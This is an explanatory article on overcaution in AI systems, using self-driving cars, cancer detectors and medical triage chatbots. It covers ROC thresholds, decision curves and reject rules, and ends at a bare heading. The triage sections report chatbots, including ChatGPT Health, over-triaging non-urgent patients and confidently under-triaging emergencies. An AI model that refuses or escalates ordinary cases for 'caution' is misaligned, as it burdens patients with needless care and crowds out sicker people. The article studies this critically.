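# Overcaution in AI systems: refused roads, missed diagnoses and how to weigh the errors

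## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Overcaution in an AI system means sacrificing more to avoid one harm than that harm warrants. Such systems usually make the same kind of judgement repeatedly, such as whether a road is safe to enter or whether a scan shows a tumour, and their designers have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to refuse the road or report the tumour. A self-driving car that refuses every road with some sign of hazard will keep its passengers out of floodwater, but it will also turn back from many roads it could have driven safely. If a cancer detector's makers would rather miss a tumour than raise a false alarm, fewer healthy people will have needless biopsies, but more tumours will grow undetected. A designer could call either setting cautious, although the car reports danger too often and the detector reports it too rarely.

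A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a danger or disease that is not there. A missed case, or false negative, is a failure to report one that is there. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, so a detector with 80% sensitivity finds 80 of every 100 tumours. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The base rate is how common the danger or disease is among the cases examined, and it depends on the population rather than the system. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

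### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Both errors arise because the evidence overlaps. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, a disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes show pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading below 10 therefore means the eye is healthy, and one above 40 means it is diseased. Readings between 10 and 40 can come from either, so no rule that uses the reading alone can sort them without mistakes. A doctor can only set a threshold, above which an eye is judged diseased, and apply it consistently. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 catches more of the diseased eyes but also flags more of the healthy ones, while raising it reduces both numbers.

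Most AI detectors work this way too. The model outputs a score, and someone has to set a threshold, even if they give it little thought. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had 121 technicians check them for cracks with ultrasound. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%, so some passed nearly every specimen as sound and others rejected nearly every one.

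A ROC curve shows every possible threshold at once. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The name is short for "receiver operating characteristic" and comes from the theory of detecting electronic signals. At the bottom left the system never raises an alarm, and at the top right it always does. Neither corner takes any skill. A car that refused every road would have 100% sensitivity to danger without using its cameras.

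Between the corners, reducing one kind of error increases the other. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a doctor who acts whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If the doctor acts at 2% instead, she finds 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly flags 50 of every 100 women without cancer, with no improvement in her skill or the X-ray. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, which the curve doesn't show.

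Discrimination is how well the scores separate real cases from harmless ones, whatever the threshold, so it is a property of the whole curve. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Swets and colleagues call discrimination "accuracy", which can be confusing because the word also means the share of correct verdicts.

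Better discrimination raises the curve, so both kinds of error can fall together. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists judged whether abnormalities on mammograms were malignant, first in their usual way and months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%, the radiologists would find 80% of the cancers instead of 67%, or about 42 more among 1,000 referred patients of whom 320 have cancer. If the threshold were set so that they still found 67%, the false-alarm rate would drop from 20% to 8%, or about 82 fewer false alarms among the same patients. A threshold between these two would reduce both errors by smaller amounts.

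A model can have good discrimination and still be useless for making decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that area unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order of risk, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that doctors commonly use for recommending advanced surgery.

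### Why a silent detector can be 99% accurate

In an invented example, a screening programme examines 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have cancer, a base rate of 1%. Its detector has two settings. Setting A has a high threshold, with 50% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. Setting B has a lower threshold, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last column shows a detector that never raises an alarm.

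| | Setting A | Setting B | Never an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 500 | 800 | 0 |
| Cancers missed | 500 | 200 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 99,005 | 94,850 | 99,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.0% |

Setting A is four points more accurate than Setting B, but it misses half of the cancers. The silent detector, which never flags anyone, is also 99.0% accurate. Setting A classifies only five more people in 100,000 correctly, because it finds 500 cancers but raises 495 false alarms, and the two count equally toward accuracy.

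A is more accurate than B because the base rate of cancer is low. With 99 healthy people for every sick one, a small shift in specificity changes more verdicts than a large shift in sensitivity. Going from A to B corrects 300 verdicts among the sick but makes 4,455 wrong among the healthy. With these same two settings, B becomes more accurate once the base rate passes about 13%. Differences in discrimination explain little of the gap in accuracy. If the scores of the sick and the healthy each follow a bell curve of the same width, A and B lie on nearly the same ROC curve, with areas under the curve of 0.97 and 0.96, so the programme has done little more than move its threshold.

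B is not necessarily the better setting. It raises nearly 15 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it finds, and only 14% of its alarms are real, compared with half of A's. With any imperfect detector, the rarer the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a luggage scanner that would catch 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. In routine use, it would produce 5 million false alarms for every real bomb.

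Weather forecasters ran into the accuracy problem in 1884, as *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of those cases. Finley predicted 28 of them, missed 23 and raised 72 false alarms, so he was right 96.6% of the time. Two months after the results appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

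The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure that same year, sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, which is known in medicine as the Youden index. Finley scores 0.52 on it and the silent forecaster scores zero. In the cancer example, Setting A would score about 0.50 and Setting B 0.75. This fixes the absurdity, but Van Calster and colleagues object that the measure treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

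Forecasters can also withhold warnings as a deliberate policy. In 1887 General William Hazen ordered an end to tornado forecasting. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes. He may have been wrong, but no percentage of correct forecasts could have shown whether he was, because that figure does not measure harm.

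The complaint that a safe system "sacrifices accuracy" can be assessed only once the speaker names the quantity that has fallen and says by how much. A detector whose makers prefer misses to false alarms may well gain accuracy in the ordinary sense but lose sensitivity. In the example, going from B to A lowers sensitivity by 30 percentage points, so the detector misses 300 more cancers. A car that turns back from good roads loses specificity. If a maker fits cheaper sensors, the system may lose discrimination, which no change of threshold can restore. Accuracy measures only how often a model is wrong, so even a real loss of accuracy would not settle whether the system is safe, which depends on what happens after a mistake. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building machine-learning products, argues that engineers can build a safe system around an unreliable model, provided other parts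 of the system keep its mistakes from doing harm.

### Roads in the same scheme

A vehicle raises a false alarm when it refuses a road it could safely drive, and misses a case when it enters one it could not. Robotics papers sometimes swap "positive" and "negative". *Topological mapping for traversability-aware long-range navigation in off-road terrain* (2024) uses "positive" for passable ground, so a "false negative" is passable ground that the robot wrongly refused. Such refusals mattered little in the study's two test explorations, because the robot had plenty of other routes. People had to step in because the robot had wrongly accepted bad ground.

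The difference between moving a threshold and improving discrimination also applies to planning paths over rough terrain. Older methods reject a path if the vehicle would tilt too far, or come too close to tipping, at any point along it. Relaxing the limit lets through more good paths and more bad ones. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *EGT*, instead changed the evidence used to judge a path. Their model predicts the course the vehicle would follow under its steering controller, and uses many such predictions to estimate the probability that the vehicle stays close to the planned line and gets far enough along it. A brief lurch no longer counts against a path if the controller can recover from it.

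In 650 simulated trials, 598 on safe paths and 52 on unsafe ones, the older methods rejected between 11.4% and 39.5% of the safe paths. The new method rejected 2.2% of the safe paths (13) and accepted 7.7% of the unsafe ones (4), for an accuracy of 97.4%. The 7.7% is based on very few cases. Because most of the paths were safe, a vehicle that accepted every path would have been right 92% of the time, even though it would have entered all 52 unsafe ones.

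The curve can be much worse on public roads. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that warn when a driving system's planned path leads to a collision. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, a monitor called RiskMonitor-G detected between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes. With one allowed every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Passengers probably wouldn't tolerate either rate. They might tolerate one false alarm an hour, but the test included only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure how many collisions the monitor would detect at that rate.

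Floodwater is harder still because the scores themselves are poor. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) explains that water varies greatly in appearance on camera and that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, often gets no reliable return from it. The paper adds that failing to detect a flooded road can be catastrophic for the vehicle and anyone in it.

*Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a detector for off-road farm vehicles that uses two thresholds: a score below 0.15 means no flood, 0.40 or more means flooded, and anything between means some water. The evaluation counted the middle band as no flood. Counting it as flood would have caught at least as many floods, with at least as many false alarms, using the same model. The full system, which combined three image models, larger models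 when needed and weather sensors, found 81% of the flooded frames, compared with 40% for a single small model. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 0.63 to 0.82. Some of that gain may come from higher scores overall rather than better separation between flooded and unflooded frames, because results at a single threshold can't distinguish the two.

When a vehicle's perception is too weak for any threshold to work well, designers tend to rule out the whole class of roads. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) notes that the more highly automated driving systems typically exclude flooded roads from the conditions they are meant to handle, because they cannot estimate how deep the water is or whether a car could get through. Without a depth estimate, a car cannot tell a shallow puddle from a deeply flooded underpass, so a rule for flooded roads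 must allow both or exclude both.

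## What makes a system cautious, and when caution is excessive

A system is cautious about a particular harm, and guarding against that harm usually exposes people to another. If a cancer detector's makers prefer misses to false alarms, the detector is cautious about needless biopsies, surgery and drugs, but incautious about undetected disease. A detector that flags every patient misses no cancer, but it puts every healthy patient through whatever follows an alarm.

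Many readers would still call the detector that flags everyone the safe one. Researchers who study triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, often talk that way. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* reports that two chatbots gave a patient with a kidney infection more urgent advice than the case needed, and links this to a "cautious approach". *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe" the same way in its title. Thomas Schenk, a doctor who spoke to Healthcare Brew (2026), wants chatbots to "err on the side of caution" because patients may not know enough to describe their problem well.

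People discussing triage can leave the harm unnamed and still understand each other, because nearly everyone thinks a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip to hospital. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) points out that a missed emergency can falsely reassure a patient and delay treatment. This shorthand is less reliable in cancer screening, where a false alarm can lead to an operation on a healthy person.

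Whether a detector set to miss some tumours is safety-driven depends on why its makers chose the setting. They may have wanted to protect healthy patients from injury during unnecessary biopsies, or to protect a hospital's budget, and the detector could make identical errors in either case. The difference would show if biopsies became painless and harmless but cost just as much as before. Makers concerned about injury would then lower the threshold to catch more tumours, while makers concerned about the budget would leave it alone. The setting can be safety-driven whether or not, as some people think, injuring a healthy person is worse than failing to help a sick one.

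A setting chosen for safety can still be overcautious. Whether it is depends on the standard used to weigh the harm it avoids against the problems it causes. One such standard is an exchange rate, the number of false alarms judged as bad as one missed case. Two people with different exchange rates can agree on every fact about a detector and still disagree about whether it is overcautious, so calling it overcautious means little unless the speaker gives the standard.

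The definition of overcaution applies to policies rather than single decisions. Any car with imperfect sensors will sometimes turn back from a road that was fine, and that may have been the right decision on the evidence it had. To show that the car is overcautious, a critic has to identify a different policy that would do better by the chosen standard across all the roads the car meets.

### Four test cases

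A car that never leaves the garage will never crash on a road, but it also takes nobody anywhere. It is overcautious by any standard that values journeys, unless every road is so dangerous that staying home is always right. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes hazard from risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, while an assessment of risk also considers how likely and how severe the harm is. Every road has some hazard, so a car that refuses all hazards can never leave the garage.

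A detector that never alarms is cautious about false alarms. In the invented screening programme, switching from Setting A to this silent detector avoids 495 false alarms but misses 500 more cancers. That is overcautious unless a false alarm is at least slightly worse than a missed cancer, which hardly anyone believes. If doctors can do nothing for the patients they find, however, a missed case does little harm and the silent detector may be the right choice, although cancelling the programme would be cheaper.

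A detector that always alarms is cautious about missed disease. Compared with Setting B, it finds 200 more cancers and raises 94,050 more false alarms, or about 470 for each extra cancer. Few people would accept that rate if each alarm led to a biopsy. Some would if it led only to a cheap and harmless blood test, but the detector would then just be a policy of testing everybody. Doctors may also learn to ignore a constant alarm, and they would then miss as many cancers as they would without it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites research in which clinicians often overrode automated medication alerts.

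The hardest case for the definition is a system whose refusal only moves the danger elsewhere. Suppose a robotaxi stops at a flooded street and lets its passenger out, and she then gets through the water in a neighbour's old car. The taxi company records no accident, but if she faces the same danger as before, the refusal has avoided no harm, so even a short delay is unjustified. The definition gives this result only if the standard counts harm to everyone affected, including people outside the vehicle and patients the system never sees. Hua and colleagues note that crowding in emergency departments is associated with delayed care and worse outcomes, so a chatbot that sends mild cases there may endanger sicker people in the queue.

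Handing a case on can also reduce the danger. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, Britain's NHS 111 online symptom checker told a patient with acute angle-closure glaucoma, an eye emergency, to speak to a nurse instead of going straight to hospital. The paper counts this as an error but calls the nurse a safety net. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how soon the nurse calls and what the nurse recommends.

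### Telling overcaution from its lookalikes

A system that is bad at telling safe cases from dangerous ones can raise many false alarms without being overcautious. A car with weak cameras might refuse a third of all good roads because any more permissive threshold would put it into deep water too often. Its makers have chosen the best threshold for those cameras, and they need better cameras to improve on it. The test for overcaution is to keep the system's scores fixed and change only the threshold. If another threshold does better by the stated standard, the current one is wrong, and if the better one is more permissive, the system is overcautious.

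Risk aversion is an attitude, and a system can act on it without deserving the criticism that it is overcautious. A risk-averse traveller may prefer a route that always takes 40 minutes to one that usually takes 25 but occasionally leaves people stranded, even if the second is faster on average. A car that picks the slower route for her serves her well, because her attitude to risk is part of the standard for judging its choice. A system can also be overcautious without risk aversion. The silent detector's makers, for example, may care only about average results but give false alarms far too much weight.

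A system that meets its specification can still be unsafe or too cautious. Khlaaf complains that AI developers treat a system as safe when it does what they intended, whereas safety engineers look for the harm a system can do while meeting its specification. If a hospital orders a tumour detector with a false-alarm rate below 1%, a detector that achieves this rate by missing half of all tumours still meets the specification. Similarly, a car that refuses flooded roads may be keeping to its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, but they may have drawn that domain too narrowly.

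A system that holds back because it lacks information is harder to classify, because waiting can look like timidity. Hua and colleagues built their benchmark partly to test this, giving 11 language models a patient's words so far and recording what each model advised. When someone writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the right response is to ask for the missing facts and give brief safety advice in the meantime. In cases where asking was right, the models made it their main recommendation only 19% of the time, or 33.5% when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. More often they sent the patient to a doctor straight away.

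A system is justified in asking a question when the answer could change its advice and the delay would do little harm. If a dizzy patient, when asked, reports weakness on one side of the body, the system should send for emergency help at once. Asking more questions at that point would be excessive caution about sending an ambulance unnecessarily.

### ChatGPT Health and errors at both ends

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, two for each of 30 medical scenarios from 21 clinical domains. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results.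 They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, combining the patient's race (Black or white) and sex with the presence or absence of two remarks. One remark gave false reassurance or false alarm, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious, and the other described an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport.

Each of the 960 prompts opened a new conversation and required the service to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already set the correct levels using clinical guidelines. For half of the 60 vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other 30, which each had one correct level.

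| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies (33 of 64), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases (83 of 128), mostly by one level, and sent none of them to the emergency department.

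Making the service more cautious about missed illness would not fix this. It rates some emergencies as not urgent enough and most non-urgent cases as too urgent, so shifting every answer in the same direction would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If every answer moved up one level of urgency, all 64 emergencies would go to the emergency department, but 287 correct answers would become too urgent, and 123 of those would send patients to the emergency department when they only needed to see a doctor within two days. Moving every answer down one level would correct most of the non-urgent cases but under-triage every emergency.

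A four-level scale has three thresholds, however, and designers can move them separately. The service was, in effect, cautious about missed illness at the bottom of the scale and about needless emergency visits at the top. Its designers could require more evidence of illness before sending someone to a doctor, and less evidence of danger before sending someone to the emergency department.

Separate thresholds help only if the system can tell the patients apart, and the evidence on that is mixed. In one asthma case the service identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Adding test results cut over-triage of non-urgent cases from 95.3% to 34.4%, but under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

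The service failed more plainly to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients in a separate test of its crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for patients who had not identified a method than for those who had. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses when laboratory results were left out and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. Lowering the threshold would make the banner appear more often, but it would not make the service rank patients correctly by risk.

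Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate failure to recognise emergencies from a badly placed threshold. Using the same vignettes, they asked several models how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. The models ranked the patients well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

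Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against over-referral. A shifted threshold can't fully explain it, though, because moving the threshold to catch more emergencies would normally add some false alarms. They also found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, and no single exchange rate between missed emergencies and false alarms can explain that gap. Because they sorted patients only into emergencies and non-emergencies, their analysis doesn't explain the over-triage of people who could have stayed at home.

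### The dispute over the test

OpenAI objected to how the researchers had tested the service. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew in March that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics reported a fuller reply, in which the company said that it had built the service for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people could use it, and that it was still working on the service's safety.

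According to the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees had also doubted that the prompts resembled what real patients write. The referee added that the 960 responses were not really 960 tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the answers, and that the emergencies covered only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues had by then tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the service missed none in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the headline figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included.

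The answer format also matters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the 60 vignettes. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. All the free-text answers counted as under-triage advised same-day care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a reading was high, but they were scored as advising care within 24–48 hours. A physician who reviewed some of the answers did not think the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

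These results make 52% a poor estimate of how often the service would fail real patients, but they don't show that it is safe. ChatGPT Health had "emergency department now" among its options and chose something less urgent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic version, in which the patient was a white man and no remarks were added. That count makes the service look better than it was, because it under-triaged the symptoms-only asthma case in 15 of 16 versions, all except the basic one.

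Conversation does not necessarily help either. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot or a source of their own choice, usually a search engine. When given the full scenarios, the chatbots recommended the right course 56% of the time. When participants described the scenarios themselves, the figure was 44%, no better than for people without a chatbot. Participants often left out facts that the chatbot needed.

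Later tests of other models still found errors in both directions. In Hua and colleagues' benchmark, the instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented cut the rate at which Mistral Large 3 failed to recommend needed professional care from 47.3% to 7.5%, but raised its rate of unnecessary recommendations from 16.3% to 43.1%. With the same instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer unnecessary recommendations but missed needed care more often. The instruction improved the overall scores of 10 of the 11 models, so it did more than shift the threshold for recommending care. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence each time, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human would have caught none of these errors.

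The *Nature Medicine* result describes ChatGPT Health in its first week, a version the public can no longer use, according to Yamin and colleagues. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Health more widely in the US on 23 July, according to an update to *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Neither Yamin and colleagues nor Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the service itself, so their results can't show whether its errors at either end have become less common.

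## How many false alarms a missed case is worth

Anyone who sets a detector's threshold puts a price on missed cases in terms of false alarms, even if they never think of it that way. A short derivation connects the price to the threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case, both measured against the correct decision for that patient, and let p be the probability that the patient has cancer. An alarm will be false with probability 1 − p, so raising it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

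p > F / (F + M).

The probability threshold for flagging a patient depends only on the ratio M/F, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case. If a missed cancer is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/16, or 6.25%. Of 16 patients at exactly that probability, on average one has cancer and 15 do not. Flagging all 16 produces 15 false alarms and flagging none produces one missed cancer, so the two policies do equal harm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

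The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. Under the rule as restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

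Measuring the harm of each error against the correct decision keeps M from being set too high, because a patient whose case is missed loses only what treatment would have gained them. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, such as a stroke, which they assume is as bad as a heart attack. For someone who would not have had a heart attack, the drug adds a 1% chance of serious harm, so F is 1. For someone who would have had one, the drug has a 10% chance of preventing it and a 1% chance of causing equal harm, so M is 9. The threshold is then 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks instead, M would be 19 and the threshold 5%. If it prevented none, no probability of a heart attack would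 justify taking it.

### Pricing the two settings

In the invented screening programme, moving from Setting A to Setting B finds 300 more cancers and causes 4,455 more false alarms. B is better only if a missed cancer is worse than about 14.9 false alarms. The table shows each policy's total harm per 100,000 people, measured in false alarms, for five different weights on a missed cancer.

| One missed cancer counts as | Never an alarm | Setting A | Setting B | Always an alarm |
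|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 1,000 | 995 | 5,150 | 99,000 |
| 10 false alarms | 10,000 | 5,495 | 6,950 | 99,000 |
| 15 false alarms | 15,000 | 7,995 | 7,950 | 99,000 |
| 50 false alarms | 50,000 | 25,495 | 14,950 | 99,000 |
| 500 false alarms | 500,000 | 250,495 | 104,950 | 99,000 |

A has the lowest weighted total of errors of the four if a missed case is worth between about 1 and 14.9 false alarms. B has the lowest total between 14.9 and about 470, and flagging everyone has the lowest above that.

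The top row counts wrong verdicts, so anyone who ranks detectors by accuracy is using an exchange rate of 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that this is odd in prostate screening, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy, making it the most common measure.

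### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) turned the threshold rule into a score for comparing detectors. Its formula is

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w.

The first term is the share of all patients whom the detector correctly flags as cases. The second is the share it flags falsely, multiplied by a weight w that converts false alarms into the same unit as found cases. The weight is F/M, the odds at the threshold probability, so at a threshold of 6.25% each false alarm cancels one-fifteenth of a found cancer. Vickers and colleagues compare this to a wine importer who has to convert euros spent into dollars before working out the profit.

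At that threshold, Setting A has a net benefit of 0.00467 and Setting B has 0.00470. B finds 800 cancers and raises 4,950 false alarms, which is worth the same as finding 470 cancers with no false alarms. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk of cancer counts each false alarm as one-ninth of a detected cancer. A is then better, with the equivalent of 445 cancers found and no false alarms, compared with 250 for B. For a doctor who would act at 2%, B is better, with 699 compared with 490 for A.

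A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside lines for treating everybody and treating nobody. A detector is worth using only where its curve is above both lines. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical model for choosing which men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, should have a biopsy. One in ten of the men has high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. A doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer is using a threshold of 10%, and so counts a miss as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At that threshold, using the model does as much good as sparing about 40 of every 100 men a needless biopsy without missing any high-grade cancer. If men are worried enough to want a biopsy at a 2% risk, biopsying all those with a raised PSA is better than using the model.

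The detector itself may also do harm or cost money, and Vickers and colleagues describe a way to include this. The analyst asks how many people it would be worth testing with a perfect detector to find one case, and subtracts one divided by that number. If the answer in the invented programme were 1,000, B's 470 would fall to 370.

### The best point on the ROC curve

The threshold on p depends only on the two costs, but the best point on the ROC curve also depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, lowering the threshold a little adds false alarms in proportion to (1 − b)F and prevents misses in proportion to bM. It is worth continuing until the two balance, which happens where the slope of the curve is

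(1 − b)F / (bM).

When the disease is rare, the slope is steep and the best point lies toward the bottom left of the curve, where there are few alarms. With a base rate of 1% and an exchange rate of 15, the slope at the best point is 6.6. Moving from Setting A to Setting B adds 30 percentage points of sensitivity and 4.5 points of false-alarm rate, a slope of 6.7, so B is only just worth it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have cancer, with the same two settings, B would be better at any exchange rate above 1.35. A cut-off chosen for the general population can be much too high for patients who doctors already suspect have the disease.

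The formula can also be used in reverse. Given the base rate and the slope at the point where a detector operates, it gives the number of false alarms a missed case would have to be worth for that point to be the best one. Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, did this with data from a large American trial in which 0.59% of the women had breast cancer. Their preferred estimate was that finding a cancer was worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. Other assumptions gave figures from 66 to 227. The method assumes that the radiologists were already working at the best point, so it can't show that they were. Patients or health officials can, however, say whether they accept the ratio that would justify the radiologists' behaviour.

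At a base rate that low, an exchange rate of 162 corresponds to a slope of about 1, where the Youden index (sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate) is highest. Giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight is therefore very different from giving a missed case and a false alarm equal weight. In the invented programme, anyone who maximises the Youden index treats one missed cancer as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

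A designer can price a car's refusals in the same way, with F as the cost of the delay or detour.

### Handing the case to a person

A system can also decline to decide. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds instead of one. They should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and order another test in between. C. K. Chow published the machine learning equivalent, the reject rule, in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If every error carries a loss of 1 and every deferral a loss of c, the system should defer when the probability lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it raises the alarm above 80%, raises no alarm below 20%, and defers in between.

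When one error is worse than the other, the band for deferring is lopsided. Let D be the loss from deferring to a person who always gets the answer right. Deferring is better than silence when p is above D/M, and better than an alarm when p is below 1 − D/F. If a miss is worth 15 false alarms and a radiologist's second look counts as half a false alarm, the system should defer when p is between 3.3% and 50%. The band narrows as D rises and closes when D reaches about 0.94 of a false alarm. The system should then go back to the single threshold of 6.25%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the band's two limits as two points on the ROC curve.

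As a system defers more cases to a person, each additional deferral prevents fewer errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's results to quantum measurement, shows that the slope of the trade-off between errors and deferrals equals the rejection threshold, the chance of error above which the system defers. If the system defers only cases in which it has a nearly 50% chance of being wrong, the person must review about two of them to prevent one mistake. If it also defers cases in which that chance is 5%, the person must review 20 of those to prevent one more.

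Real reviewers also make mistakes and take time, and D has to include both. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Giorgio Fumera and colleagues showed the rule performs poorly when the machine's probability estimates are far off. A system that is confidently wrong, as the chatbots were when they under-triaged psychiatric emergencies, never puts its errors in the band.

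### When nobody knows the price, or people disagree about it

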